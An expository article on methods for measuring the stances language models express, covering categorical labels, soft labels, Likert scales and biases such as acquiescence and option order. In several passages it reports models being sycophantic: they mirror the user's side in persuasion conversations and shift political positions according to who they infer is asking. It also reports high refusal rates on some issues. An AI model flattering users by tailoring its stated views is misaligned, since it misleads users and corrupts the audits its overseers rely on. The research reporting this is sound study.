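# Categorical and graded measurement of the opinions language models express

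## What is being measured when a language model expresses an opinion?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and their users ask them about abortion, immigration, taxes and other issues that divide the public. Some of the answers favour one side. Researchers want to know which side the answers favour, how strongly, and whether training changes this, so they must turn the text into data. Some researchers classify the answers as support, neutral or oppose. Others ask the model for a rating, measure the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, or score its open-ended answers.

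In this work, an "opinion" is the stance a piece of text takes on a stated issue or claim, so it is a property of the model's output. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) write in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* that they do not regard models as having opinions of their own, and that the output reflects the views of people involved in the design. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone made a similar distinction for people in *Attitudes Can Be Measured* (1928). He used "opinion" for what a person says and "attitude" for everything the person feels and thinks about the topic. He argued that a scale measures only the attitude expressed, and that if people misrepresent themselves, it measures the attitude they want others to believe they have.

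Whether a model has anything that corresponds to an attitude is an open question. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether models act as if they held beliefs. If a model does, a single hidden number per case should be enough to reconstruct its answers to many different prompts about that case. The probabilities that models state in words are fairly good measures of such a belief, especially in the more capable models, though the test covers only decision problems. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports contrary evidence. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave varying answers to the same subjective question under settings meant to limit randomness, while their answers to mathematical problems stayed consistent. The subjective task was emoji prediction, which is quite different from expressing a political conviction. Researchers can measure stance without settling whether models have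 attitudes, because they are measuring the output.

### Survey questions, put to machines

Thurstone pictured an attitude as a point on a line. For attitudes to war and peace, the line ran from extreme pacifism to extreme militarism, with a neutral zone in between. A person's point showed which side they took and how far they were from the middle. Respondents accepted or rejected statements that already had positions on the line, and the average position of the statements they accepted became their own. The hard part was defining the unit, because Thurstone wanted any two statements one unit apart to differ by the same amount of attitude. In 1932 Rensis Likert, another American psychologist, proposed a simpler method. Respondents mark each statement on an ordered set of options, called a Likert scale, which now usually runs from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researcher then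 adds up the numbers assigned to the options they chose.

Two datasets from 2023 applied survey questions to language models on a large scale. Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in the American Trends Panel, a series of US polls by the Pew Research Center. They compared nine models with the US public as a whole and with 60 demographic groups. GlobalOpinionQA has 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used it in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* to compare an Anthropic model with respondents country by country. They concede that the surveys were not designed for language models and that their construct validity, or how well they measure what they are meant to measure, is limited in this use.

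A third instrument, the Political Compass Test, is an online questionnaire of 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned", each with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral one. A weighted sum of the answers places the respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found 12 studies that had given the test to language models by February 2024. Ten of them worded the prompt to make the model pick one of the four options. Critics of the test include Chatterjee (2026), who objects to its scoring in *Navigating the digital spectrum*.

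### How an answer comes about

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software then usually draws one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. At temperature 1 the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the more likely tokens, so at 0.7 an 80–20 split between two tokens becomes roughly 88–12. At zero the software always picks the most likely token.

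Röttger and colleagues set the temperature to zero so that a given prompt would always produce the same answer, whereas Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, sampled repeatedly at temperature 1 to estimate how the answers were distributed. At temperature 1, a single answer of "agree" could come from a model that agrees 55% of the time or 99% of the time.

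The probabilities come from training. In pre-training, developers fit the model to a large body of text, after which it only continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The model usually learns first to imitate example answers, and then from people's preferences between answers or from some other reward. To look for a value shift, a change in the stances a model expresses between two points in time, researchers often compare the model before and after post-training.

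### From question to conclusion

Researchers get from a survey question to a claim such as "this model leans left" in five steps: elicitation, response, scoring, averaging and comparison. Elicitation is how the researcher asks the question, including the answer options offered. The response is what the model returns, which may be a letter, a rating, a paragraph or a set of probabilities. Scoring turns the response into a label or a number. The researcher then averages over many answers and compares the result with a reference point such as a human population, another model or an earlier version of the same model.

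OpinionQA shows the whole chain, with the last two links in reverse order. The prompt contains the survey question and its lettered options. The response is the model's next-token probability for each letter. Santurkar and colleagues set aside the option to refuse, rescale the other probabilities to add up to one, and number the options 1, 2, 3 and so on. A hedging option at the end, such as "about the same", gets the mean of the other numbers. They then compute the Wasserstein distance between the model's distribution and the human one, which is the least total movement of probability along the scale needed to turn one into the other. With N options, the alignment on a question is 1 − distance/(N − 1), and the final score is the average over all questions.

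Suppose everyone in the survey answers "a great deal", the highest of four options. A model with all its probability on the next option, "a fair amount", gets an alignment of 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. A model with all its probability on "not at all" gets 0. GlobalOpinionQA starts from the same kind of probabilities but uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the options, so both models are equally far from the public. Only the way the researcher compares distributions makes the answers graded in one instrument and categorical in the other.

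The same choice comes up elsewhere in the chain, and a study can decide it differently each time:

| Link | Categorical version | Graded version |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Offer "support", "neutral" and "oppose" | Ask for a rating from 1 to 10 |
| Response | Record the option chosen | Record the probability of every option |
| Scoring | Give free text one of three labels | Give free text a score from −1 to +1 |
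| Averaging | Count the share of answers in support | Take the mean score |
| Comparison | See whether the majority side has changed | Measure how far the mean has moved |

Researchers often measure opinions in free text with an LLM judge, a language model that labels or scores what another model wrote. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o sort free-text answers into support, neutral and oppose, but they averaged the judge's probabilities for the three labels, so their final figures are graded. Researchers can also turn graded ratings into categories. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) asked models for ratings on scales of up to ten points. When the supplied text didn't answer a question, they treated ratings around the middle of the scale as "unknown", which in effect divides the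 scale into three categories.

Later steps cannot correct for a poor elicitation. When asked directly about abortion, many assistants say that, as an AI, they have no personal opinions. Researchers who accept this reply in a questionnaire count the model as neutral, while those who force a choice record a preference even though the model would have refused to answer a real user. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) makes both criticisms.

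The opinions a model expresses also depend on who the prompt suggests is asking, so a political lean measured with one prompt reflects both the model and the prompt. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave the Political Compass Test and two sets of Pew questions to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and varied only what the prompt said about the asker. With the usual bare prompt, all six models came out left of centre. GPT-5's average stance score on the Political Compass Test was about −1.07 on a scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right), but it was +0.47 when the prompt introduced the asker as a conservative Republican. The bare prompt also suggests a particular kind of asker. When Törnberg and Schimmel had the models describe who was likely to be asking, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or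 academic.

Opinions are also hard to compare over time, a problem Thurstone had already seen when measuring people's attitudes. An apparent change of attitude may be measurement error, and researchers can tell the two apart only if they estimate that error.

### What the numbers permit

How much arithmetic an answer will bear depends on the kind of data it supplies. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, gave the classification that most textbooks still use. Nominal data are names without an order, such as which of several taxes a respondent would raise first; one can count them and report the commonest. Ordinal data have an order but unknown gaps, and they permit a median as well. Interval data have equal steps, like degrees Celsius, and only these strictly permit a mean. (Stevens's fourth class, ratio data, also has a true zero.)

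Answers on a Likert scale are ordinal at face value, since nobody knows whether the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" is as large as the step from "neutral" to "agree". Researchers average them anyway. Stevens thought the resulting means were wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal, but he saw little purpose in outlawing a practice that often led to useful results. Some statisticians, including Velleman and Wilkinson in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, go further and reject his classification of scales as a guide to method.

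The assumption that answer options are equally spaced is easy to overlook with language models, because the numbers come out of a formula. OpinionQA numbers its options in equal steps, yet Merzlyakova and colleagues judge only about 40% of its answer sets to be clearly ordered. Some of the others are plain categories, for which a distance between options 1 and 3 reflects the numbering more than the answers. Anyone who codes support, neutral and oppose as +1, 0 and −1 and takes the mean also assumes that neutral lies exactly halfway between the other two.

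### Direction, intensity, certainty and consistency

Even a well-built score may combine four quantities that can vary independently. *Direction* is the side an answer takes, such as for or against the claim that governments should tax large fortunes every year. *Intensity* is how strongly it takes that side. "A small levy may be worth trying" and "it is a scandal that no such tax exists" both favor the tax, but the second is much more intense. *Certainty* is how much probability the model puts on the answer, so a model with 98% on "agree" is more certain than one with 55%. *Consistency* is how far the answer stays the same when the question is reworded. A model has low consistency if it agrees with the original claim but answers no when asked whether the very rich should pay a yearly tax on what they own.

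Certainty and intensity are the easiest to mix up. A model that puts 98% probability on "slightly agree" is almost certain of a mild stance. Certainty also differs from a confident tone, because a model can produce the words "perhaps a wealth tax would help" every time it is asked. In GlobalOpinionQA, the model was given a choice between a good democracy and a strong economy, and it put 1.35% probability on the economy, which 41.2% of American respondents chose. The model was very certain, but a question with only two options doesn't measure intensity.

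Scherrer and colleagues defined separate measures for three of the four. They gave 28 models 1,367 short moral scenarios, each with two possible actions, and asked about every scenario in six forms (three templates, each with the actions in both orders). They measure direction by the total probability of all the wordings that express the same choice, which they estimate from repeated samples. They measure certainty by entropy, −Σ p log p, which is zero when one action has all the probability and highest when the two are equally probable. Consistency is 1 when all six question forms give the same distribution, and it falls as the distributions move away from their average. They don't measure intensity, because a choice between two actions has no degrees.

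Averaging a model's answers over different wordings can hide whether the model is uncertain or inconsistent. Suppose two models are asked the wealth-tax question in six wordings. The first splits its probability evenly between supporting and opposing the tax in every wording. The second puts all its probability on supporting the tax in three wordings and on opposing it in the other three. Both average 50–50, but the first has the highest possible entropy and a consistency of 1, while the second has zero entropy within each wording and, with base-2 logarithms, a consistency of 0. Scherrer and colleagues admit that the second pattern is hard to interpret, because the model seems to encode a definite belief that changes with the phrasing.

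Consistency also varies by issue. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh et al., 2026) tested five prompting techniques on nine models and 24 politically sensitive issues. The techniques changed some stances but not others, such as those on the blockade of Qatar. Grok-3-mini was the most persistent model overall and Mistral-7B the least, but a single consistency score for either would not show which of its stances a change of prompt can alter.

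## What does a support, neutral or oppose label record, and what does it hide?

The simplest way to turn an answer into data is to label it support, neutral or oppose. The label records direction but not intensity, so a mild endorsement of a wealth tax gets the same label as a strong one. A single label also can't show certainty or consistency, though researchers can learn something about both by labelling many answers to the same question.

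### A scheme made for tweets

The labels come from stance detection, the task of working out from a text whether its author is for or against a given target. *SemEval-2016 Task 6* (Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2016) was a competition in this task, using 4,870 English tweets about six targets, including atheism, Hillary Clinton and the legalization of abortion. At least eight people read each tweet and chose one of four options: the author supports the target, opposes it, is neutral towards it, or gives no clue. Fewer than 1% of the tweets were labelled neutral, so Mohammad and colleagues merged the last two options into a class called "neither". They warned that a lack of evidence for either side doesn't make an author neutral. A tweet that mentions both strengths and weaknesses of Clinton suggests a neutral stance, but most tweets in the merged class give no clue to the author's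 stance.

Merging these classes did little harm with tweets, because so few tweets were neutral. It matters more when a language model is asked directly about a tax, because a reply that takes no side is then a finding in itself. Yet the merged class is still used, often under the name "neutral". *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026) uses that label for text that has no discernible stance, is unrelated, only reports information or is too ambiguous to classify.

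A label always refers to a particular target, and the reader has to infer the author's stance toward it. The same tweet counts as "favour" if the target is the legalization of abortion and as "against" if the target is the pro-life movement. In another of the 2016 examples, the author calls Jeb Bush the only sane Republican candidate. The tweet doesn't mention Donald Trump, but readers can infer that its author opposes him.

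An advantage of three-way labels is that anyone can understand a result such as "62% of the model's answers supported a tax" and check it by reading a sample of the answers. Deciding which side an answer takes, if any, is easier than deciding whether it deserves a 7 or an 8. Researchers also don't have to assume that the steps between labels are equal, as long as they report the share of answers with each label and don't convert the labels to +1, 0 and −1.

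Annotators still disagree about which label to choose. Agreement among the 2016 annotators was 73.1%, and it rose to 81.85% when Mohammad and colleagues kept only the tweets on which at least 60% of annotators chose the same label. Language models can do similar labelling cheaply, but they also make mistakes. Li and colleagues gave 3,006 English texts to five systems without training them for the task, and the systems matched the reference labels 75% to 79% of the time.

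Most of the best systems' mistakes involve the neutral label. On 2,584 Chinese conversations, GPT-5.6 confused "favour" with "against" only 35 times, but confused one of them with "neutral" 620 times. A cheaper model, Qwen3.8-Flash, reversed the direction 462 times, so researchers can't assume that every judge will get even the direction right. All five systems did worse when the target was a full claim than when it was a noun phrase, which is a problem for opinion research, where the target is usually a claim.

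### Two cuts through a continuous scale

A threshold model shows what happens to intensity. Suppose every answer has a stance *s* between −1 (complete opposition) and +1 (complete support), and whoever assigns the labels applies two cuts, *a* and *b*:

- oppose if *s* < *a*
- neutral if *a* ≤ *s* ≤ *b*
- support if *s* > *b*

With cuts at −0.3 and +0.3, answers at 0.35 and 0.95 both count as support. An answer at 0.28 counts as neutral, although it is much closer to 0.35 than 0.95 is. MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002) make the same point about people in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*. A researcher who splits a scale in the middle treats two people just either side of the cut as different, and two people far apart on the same side as equal.

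The model also implies that labels register a change only when answers cross a cut. The share of answers labelled "support" is the part of the distribution above *b*. If every answer moves up by a small amount *d*, this share grows by about *f*(*b*) × *d*, where *f*(*b*) is the density of answers at the cut. A tiny shift can therefore change the share a lot if many answers sit just below the cut. If all the answers lie well inside their bands, even a considerable change in intensity can leave all three shares unchanged.

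Nobody writes down the cuts between labels, and different judges apply different ones. In one test in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, four LLM judges labelled the same 300 conversations with the same instructions. Grok 4.2 called 21% neutral, while the other three called 10% to 13% neutral. In the threshold model, this means Grok applied a wider neutral band. A researcher who changed judges between two measurements could mistake this difference for a value shift.

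### The statistical price

Statisticians have long known what it costs to cut a graded variable into groups. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether stance scores rise with some other quantity, such as the amount of post-training a model has had. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, calculated how much of a correlation remains after a split into two groups. If both variables follow a normal distribution, the correlation *r* shrinks to *e* × *r*, where

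*e* = *h* / √(*p*(1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the share of cases on one side of the cut and *h* is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut. For a cut at the mean, *p* is 0.5 and *h* is 0.399, so *e* is 0.798. The share of variance that one variable explains in the other is the square of the correlation, so it falls to about 64% of its former value. Cohen showed that splitting a variable is like throwing away data. With a true correlation of 0.30 and 80 cases, a researcher who splits one variable has the same chance of detecting the relationship as one who keeps the full scale with only 50 cases.

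Three labels lose less information than two labels do. If the labels count as +1, 0 and −1 and the cuts are equally far from the mean, the same reasoning gives a factor of *h* × √(2/*q*), where *q* is the share of answers in each outer group. With a third of the answers under each label, about 79% of the explained variance remains. With 90% of the answers under "neutral", only about 43% remains. The second case matters for assistants that avoid taking sides, because most of their answers are labelled "neutral".

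These figures assume a normal distribution, and a model's answers may not follow one. If a model alternates between two stock replies, it has only two stances to record, so grouping its answers loses no information. MacCallum and colleagues accept that grouping could be justified if the underlying variable consisted of separate types, but they think this is rare in psychology. They also warn against using grouped data just because it gives a stronger result. In their simulations with a true correlation of 0.10 and samples of 50, the split increased the measured correlation by chance in 41% of samples.

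### What "neutral" contains

The threshold model treats neutral answers as a band in the middle of a line. In practice the label also collects answers that have no position on the line at all. Six kinds of answer can end up there, and researchers code them differently. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, first asks whether a system takes a position of its own, refuses to, or states one side as plain fact. Only answers that don't refuse then receive a score from 0 to 10. The benchmark in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, called LLM-Bias-Bench, has four labels: agree, disagree, neutral and refusal. Applied to the claim that governments should tax large fortunes every year, the definitions give roughly these results:

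| Kind of answer | Sample answer | Mohammad and colleagues | LLM-Bias-Bench | Timoneda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced argument | "Supporters point to inequality, and opponents expect the rich to leave." | Neither | Neutral | Refusal |
| Hedged leaning | "The objections are serious, but on balance a small levy seems worthwhile." | Favour | Agree | Position, on the side of support |
| Refusal | "As an AI, I don't take sides on tax policy." | Neither | Refusal | Refusal |
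| Indifference | "I don't mind whether they do or not." | Neither | No obvious label | Position, near the midpoint |
| Ambivalence | "I find the case for it and the case against it equally convincing." | Neither | Neutral | Position, near the midpoint |
| Off-topic text | "Here is how to fill in an income tax return." | Neither | No obvious label | Refusal |

Only the hedged leaning, of the six, has a direction, and a judge who gives more weight to the hedge than to the conclusion will call it neutral. Five-point rubrics for free text reduce this problem by giving mild support its own grade, but they still need a middle category. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) uses such a rubric to grade political texts that models wrote on issues in the 2026 Swedish election. Its middle grade covers descriptive, explanatory, unclear and roughly balanced text, and refusals have a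 separate code.

Balanced answers are the hardest to compare between studies, because LLM-Bias-Bench labels an answer that sets out both sides and endorses neither as neutral, while Timoneda's definition counts it as a refusal. This difference helps explain why published refusal rates vary so much. Timoneda found that GPT-5.5 refused in 7% of its answers on abortion, while the other five systems refused in 76% to 100%. The Swedish study classified only 0.9% of 146,350 outputs as refusals, but it gave models writing tasks, which are easier to complete without stating an opinion. *MillStone* (2025), which asked models to take a stance on controversial issues, reports an average refusal rate of 0.2% for most models. The exception was Claude Opus 4, which refused in more than 30% of its responses on 19 issues.

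Refusals also distort averages when researchers place them at the midpoint, which Timoneda describes as the usual practice. For example, three systems could all average 5 on a scale from 0 (abortion should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases) if one refuses to answer anyone, another always gives a moderate answer, and the third tells liberals that abortion should be legal and conservatives that it should be banned.

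Timoneda's experiment, which used 7,500 scripted conversations with randomly assigned political identities for the user, found something close to the last case. DeepSeek V4 Flash refused in 76% of its answers on abortion. When it took a position, its average score was 0.09 with strongly conservative users and up to 8.21 with others. Counting the refusals as 5 made the system look moderate. Only 178 answers took a position, so the exact averages for those answers are less certain than the pattern.

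Even if every label is correct, an overall count of neutral labels can also hide differences in which users a model refuses. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but refused in 97% of its answers to everyone else.

### Refusals under pressure

If a model declines to give an opinion, forcing it to choose between "agree" and "disagree" would only record the refusal as a preference. Treating its first disclaimer as neutrality is no more reliable, according to *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, because the model may take a side later in the conversation.

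LLM-Bias-Bench therefore replaces the questionnaire with conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 plays a user who is undecided about a claim, agrees with it or disagrees with it, and talks to the model under test for five turns. In the direct version the user asks for the model's opinion and presses harder each time. In the indirect version the user argues about the issue but never asks what the model thinks. An LLM judge then labels the model's final reply and must cite evidence from the text. The benchmark covers 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese, from abortion to free will. Each of the 13 assistants had 228 conversations, covering every topic with all three users in both versions.

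Models that began neutral often took a side later in the conversation. When the judge labelled every turn in a sample of 289 conversations, the label stayed the same throughout in only 31.5%. The most common changes were from neutral to agree and from neutral to disagree. When an undecided user kept asking for an opinion, the models took a side in 96% of conversations by the fourth turn. The amount of neutrality a researcher reports therefore depends heavily on whether they stop after the first reply or the fourth.

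The benchmark also combines the labels from the three users to detect sycophancy, which no single label can show. A model counts as sycophantic on a topic if it agrees with the claim when the user does and rejects it when the user does. For the median model, this happened on 50% of topics in the direct version and 79% in the indirect one. A model that agrees with two of the users and is neutral with the third gets the label "leaning agree", which measures consistency across users, not how strongly the model agrees.

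Even when refusal has its own label, researchers can count it by conversation or by topic. Llama 4 Maverick refused in 29.8% of its direct conversations, but it refused all three users on only 7.9% of topics. In the indirect version, refusals fell to 1% or less for every model.

LLM-Bias-Bench supports recording refusals separately and asking more than once, but it is weaker evidence that the final reply reveals an opinion the model already had. From the third turn of the direct version, the user tells the model to pick a side, which makes this a forced choice spread over a conversation, although the model can still refuse. The indirect version avoids that demand but exposes the model to one-sided arguments, and the amount of mirroring suggests that the arguments often create the stance the judge records. The labels are also noisy. When the same 148 conversations ran twice with identical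 settings, 79.1% of the verdicts matched, and the paper recommends an error margin of about 20% for the verdict on any one topic.

### Soft labels

A single label doesn't show how close the judge's decision was. Researchers can keep this information by recording a soft label, which is the judge's probability for each of the three options. A hedged answer might get 0.6 for support, 0.3 for neutral and 0.1 for oppose. Researchers can then average these values over many answers, as Bhatia and colleagues do to track support, neutrality and opposition separately during post-training.

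There is some evidence that the extra numbers are informative. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, had three models state probabilities for the possible categories of a text, and compared them with the votes of human annotators. The annotators had classified news sentences as factual, opinionated or mixed, and had checked online comments for hate speech. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the probabilities were closer to the human votes than a single label was. With Claude Sonnet 5 and the news sentences, for example, the average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the votes was 0.130 for the probabilities and 0.259 for single labels.

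Wang and Li found that when a model labelled a sentence factual or opinionated, a higher probability generally went with more human votes for that label. They found no such trend for sentences labelled "mixed". These categories aren't stances, but "mixed" is the closest to "neutral", so a judge's probability of 0.8 for neutral may deserve less trust than the same probability for support.

Soft labels also didn't reliably improve the conclusions by themselves. Wang and Li used them in regressions, for instance to test whether opinionated sentences were more common in partisan news outlets than in centrist ones. The soft versions came closer to the results from human labels in only five of nine comparisons. They won all nine once the researchers corrected them with a small random sample of human labels. The correction replaces the model's value *g* for each text with

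*g* + (*S*/*π*)(*y* − *g*)

where *y* is the human label, *π* is the probability of choosing the text for human reading, and *S* is 1 if the text was chosen and 0 if not. The model supplies a value for every text, and the human sample estimates how far those values are off. A study of model opinions could do the same by having people label a few hundred of the answers.

An averaged soft label is easy to misread because the same average can come from uncertainty about individual answers, variety among the answers, or both. Suppose ten answers average 0.6 for support and 0.4 for neutral. The judge may have given each answer those same scores, or it may have given six answers a full score for support and four a full score for neutral.

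Researchers can separate the judge's doubt about each answer from variation among the answers if they keep the judge's probabilities for each one. The entropy of the average label equals the average entropy of the individual soft labels, which measures doubt, plus a term for how much those labels differ from one another, which measures variation. In this example the total is 0.97 bits. All of it comes from doubt if the judge gave every answer the same 60/40 split between support and neutral, and all of it comes from variation if the judge was sure that six answers were supportive and four were neutral.

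Neither part measures intensity. A mild endorsement and a strong one can both get a probability of 1 for support, because a judge may have no doubt about the direction of either. In the threshold model, a soft label can vary with intensity only near a cut, where a slightly stronger answer makes the judge less hesitant.

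## What does a Likert scale add, and what distortions does it bring?

Soft labels don't measure the intensity of an opinion, but a researcher can ask the model to state it on a Likert scale. For example, the researcher can give the model the claim that governments should tax large fortunes every year and ask it to pick a point on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The answer gives both a direction and a stated strength, and nobody has to judge any text. On a seven-point scale, the formula *s* = (*d* − 4)/3 converts the chosen digit *d* into a stance between −1 and +1, so "slightly agree" (5) becomes 0.33 and "strongly agree" (7) becomes 1.

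There is good evidence that such ratings can be stable. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Haonan Huang (2026) asked ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models to rate how acceptable two opposed courses of action were in each of a set of moral dilemmas. The request had 24 versions, which varied the wording, the range of numbers and which end of the scale meant "acceptable". On a stance scale from −1 to +1, the typical spread between versions was about 0.14, while stances on different dilemmas covered the whole scale. But each stance was the difference between the ratings of the two actions, which cancels some biases that distort a single rating.

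### Points, midpoints and labels

A scale with more points lets a model express finer differences, though adding points soon stops helping. Merzlyakova and colleagues found that models' answers on two-point scales matched human survey answers much less well than their answers on longer scales, but that results changed little beyond four points.

Longer scales also make answers harder to reproduce. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses*, gave nine models 62 questions from the World Values Survey. They asked each question in its original form and in 11 altered forms, 25 times per form, for a total of 167,400 interviews. Nearly all the models reproduced their original distribution of answers less often on ten-point scales than on four-point ones. This is partly because more options leave more room for small differences.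 *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) warns of the same effect in its own questions on healthcare decisions. The typical model gave its most common answer in 68% to 84% of trials on the five-point questions and in 63% to 73% on the seven-point ones, but this doesn't prove that it was less certain on the longer scale.

A scale without a midpoint forces a model to lean one way even when it has no view, but adding a midpoint draws some models towards the centre. Rupprecht and colleagues compared scales with and without a middle option, and Llama-3.3-70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral-7B answered closer to the centre when it was included. When "don't know" was removed from the list, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B shifted weakly towards the centre, perhaps because they gave middle ratings where they would otherwise have refused. A neutral rating may therefore be a refusal, as a neutral label can be.

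A Likert scale's labels need not be balanced around its numerical midpoint. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) uses a questionnaire that describes a person and asks how similar the respondent is to that person. Four of its six options, from "very much like me" to "a little like me", indicate some similarity. The midpoint falls between two of these four, so treating it as neutral would misread mild agreement.

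Models also differ in how consistently they answer when a scale's labels change. Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?*, gave eight models 1,235 questions, each with five reworded scales and six orders of the options. Models that had only been through pre-training sometimes reversed their position on the same question. Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, cut the variance in answers by about half. A difference between a model's answers before and after post-training can therefore reflect both a change in values and an improved ability to use the scale.

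### Agreement regardless of content

People tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, a tendency called acquiescence. If a model has the same tendency and every statement in a questionnaire favours the left, the model will look left-wing. Researchers therefore often mix statements that favour opposite sides and recode the answers so that a high score always indicates the same side, as *Framing the Narrative* (2026) does where necessary.

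Tjuatja and colleagues (2024) looked for several human survey biases in nine models and found no consistent human-like pattern. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, objects that they tested acquiescence on only 176 questions and used ambiguous wordings such as "wouldn't you say". He gave five models almost 38,000 variations of questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. In a typical neutral version, he asked whether a contract clause was valid or void. In other versions, he asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

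In English, switching from the neutral version to the plain yes/no question raised the number of negative answers by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. Braun concluded that the models favour the word "no" whether it signals agreement or disagreement. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

His counts support a weaker conclusion. Braun compares the number of "no" answers to the "disagree" question with the number of "void" answers in the neutral version, although "no" to the "disagree" question means "valid". A better test is to add up the "no" answers to the "agree" and "disagree" questions. A perfectly consistent model would answer "no" to exactly one question in each pair, giving 3,394 "no" answers in the English data. Llama-3.1-8B gave only 2,505, so it answered "yes" to both questions more often than "no" to both. Three other models also leaned towards "yes", and GPT-4o was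 nearly balanced at 3,453. Rejection of the original proposition (for example, that the clause is valid) did increase in all five models under all three wordings.

Other tests suggest the direction of the habit depends on the model. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found some models strongly biased towards "yes" and others towards "no". In *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), models judged whether an action was wise, and then whether it was unwise or a mistake. Five models, including phi-4, kept the same view, saying "yes" to "wise" in 19% to 36% of cases and to the reversed wordings in 75% to 90%. Four others, including three Qwen3.5 models, switched sides when the wording was reversed, which suggests their original stance came from a preference for one answer word.

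A yes/no question confounds preferences for a word, for a place in the list, and for affirming whatever the question proposes. Huang separated these by asking models both whether they approved and whether they opposed, reversing the order of the answers, and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to +1, of which −0.70 was a pull towards the word "no" and −0.21 came from position. GPT-5.6-Luna seemed nearly unbiased with "yes" and "no", at −0.08, but with A and B it had a pull of +0.42 towards affirming the proposition, which is closer to human acquiescence.

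None of these tests used an agreement scale. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) did compare models with people on statements and their reversals, and every model distinguished between the two less sharply than people did. On an index of acquiescence, the median text-generating model differed from people by only 0.21 human standard deviations. The differences for decision models, a separate class of systems, ranged from −0.27 to +3.54.

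A researcher can estimate a model's tendency to agree regardless of content by asking about a claim and its opposite. Suppose a model answers "agree" (+1 on a scale from −2 to +2) both to the claim that governments should tax large fortunes and to the claim that they should not. Its stance is half the difference between the two ratings, (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and its tendency to agree is half their sum, (1 + 1)/2 = 1. If the researcher had asked only about the first claim, the model would have appeared to support the tax. The method assumes that the tendency shifts both ratings equally and that the second claim is the opposite of the first.

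### The order of the options

The order of the options in a prompt can also change a rating substantially. Rupprecht and colleagues reversed the answer scale and found that all nine models favoured whichever option came last. Llama-3.1-8B chose an option over 20 times as often when it came last as when it came first. This is possible only if the model chose the option less than 5% of the time when it came first, so it is an extreme case. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that reversing the scale moved the mean answer of models imitating demographic groups by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 of a point on a five-point scale. These models also favoured later options.

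Not all models share that preference. Kandlinger and colleagues found that models without post-training favoured the first option. In Huang's yes/no tests, the Gemini models tended to choose the option listed first and several Claude models the one listed last, but these tendencies could reverse when he used other labels. A fixed correction for "recency" would therefore make some results worse.

A common precaution is to ask each question with the options in both orders and average the answers. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) keeps the numbers in place and reverses the labels, so that 5 means the opposite end of the scale in the second version. This exposes a preference for the number 5 or for the last position, but can't distinguish between them. Studies also need to report the difference between the two versions, because a model that always chooses the last option will look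 neutral on average.

### Seven-point ratings of reworded policies

In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Langchen Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) tested how the grammar of a statement affects its rating on a seven-point scale. They rewrote 239 policy statements from voting advice questionnaires in six ways. Four rewrites kept the meaning, for example by switching between active and passive. The other two reversed it, with "not" or with an opposite term such as "unable" for "able". Two Gemma 3 models and two Qwen3 models rated each version 30 times.

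Rewrites that changed the grammar but kept the meaning still changed the ratings. With Gemma-3-4B, the typical difference was 0.63 to 1.23 scale points, depending on the rewrite, compared with 0.24 to 0.42 points from random sampling. Differences between policies were larger, at 2.10 to 2.31 points.

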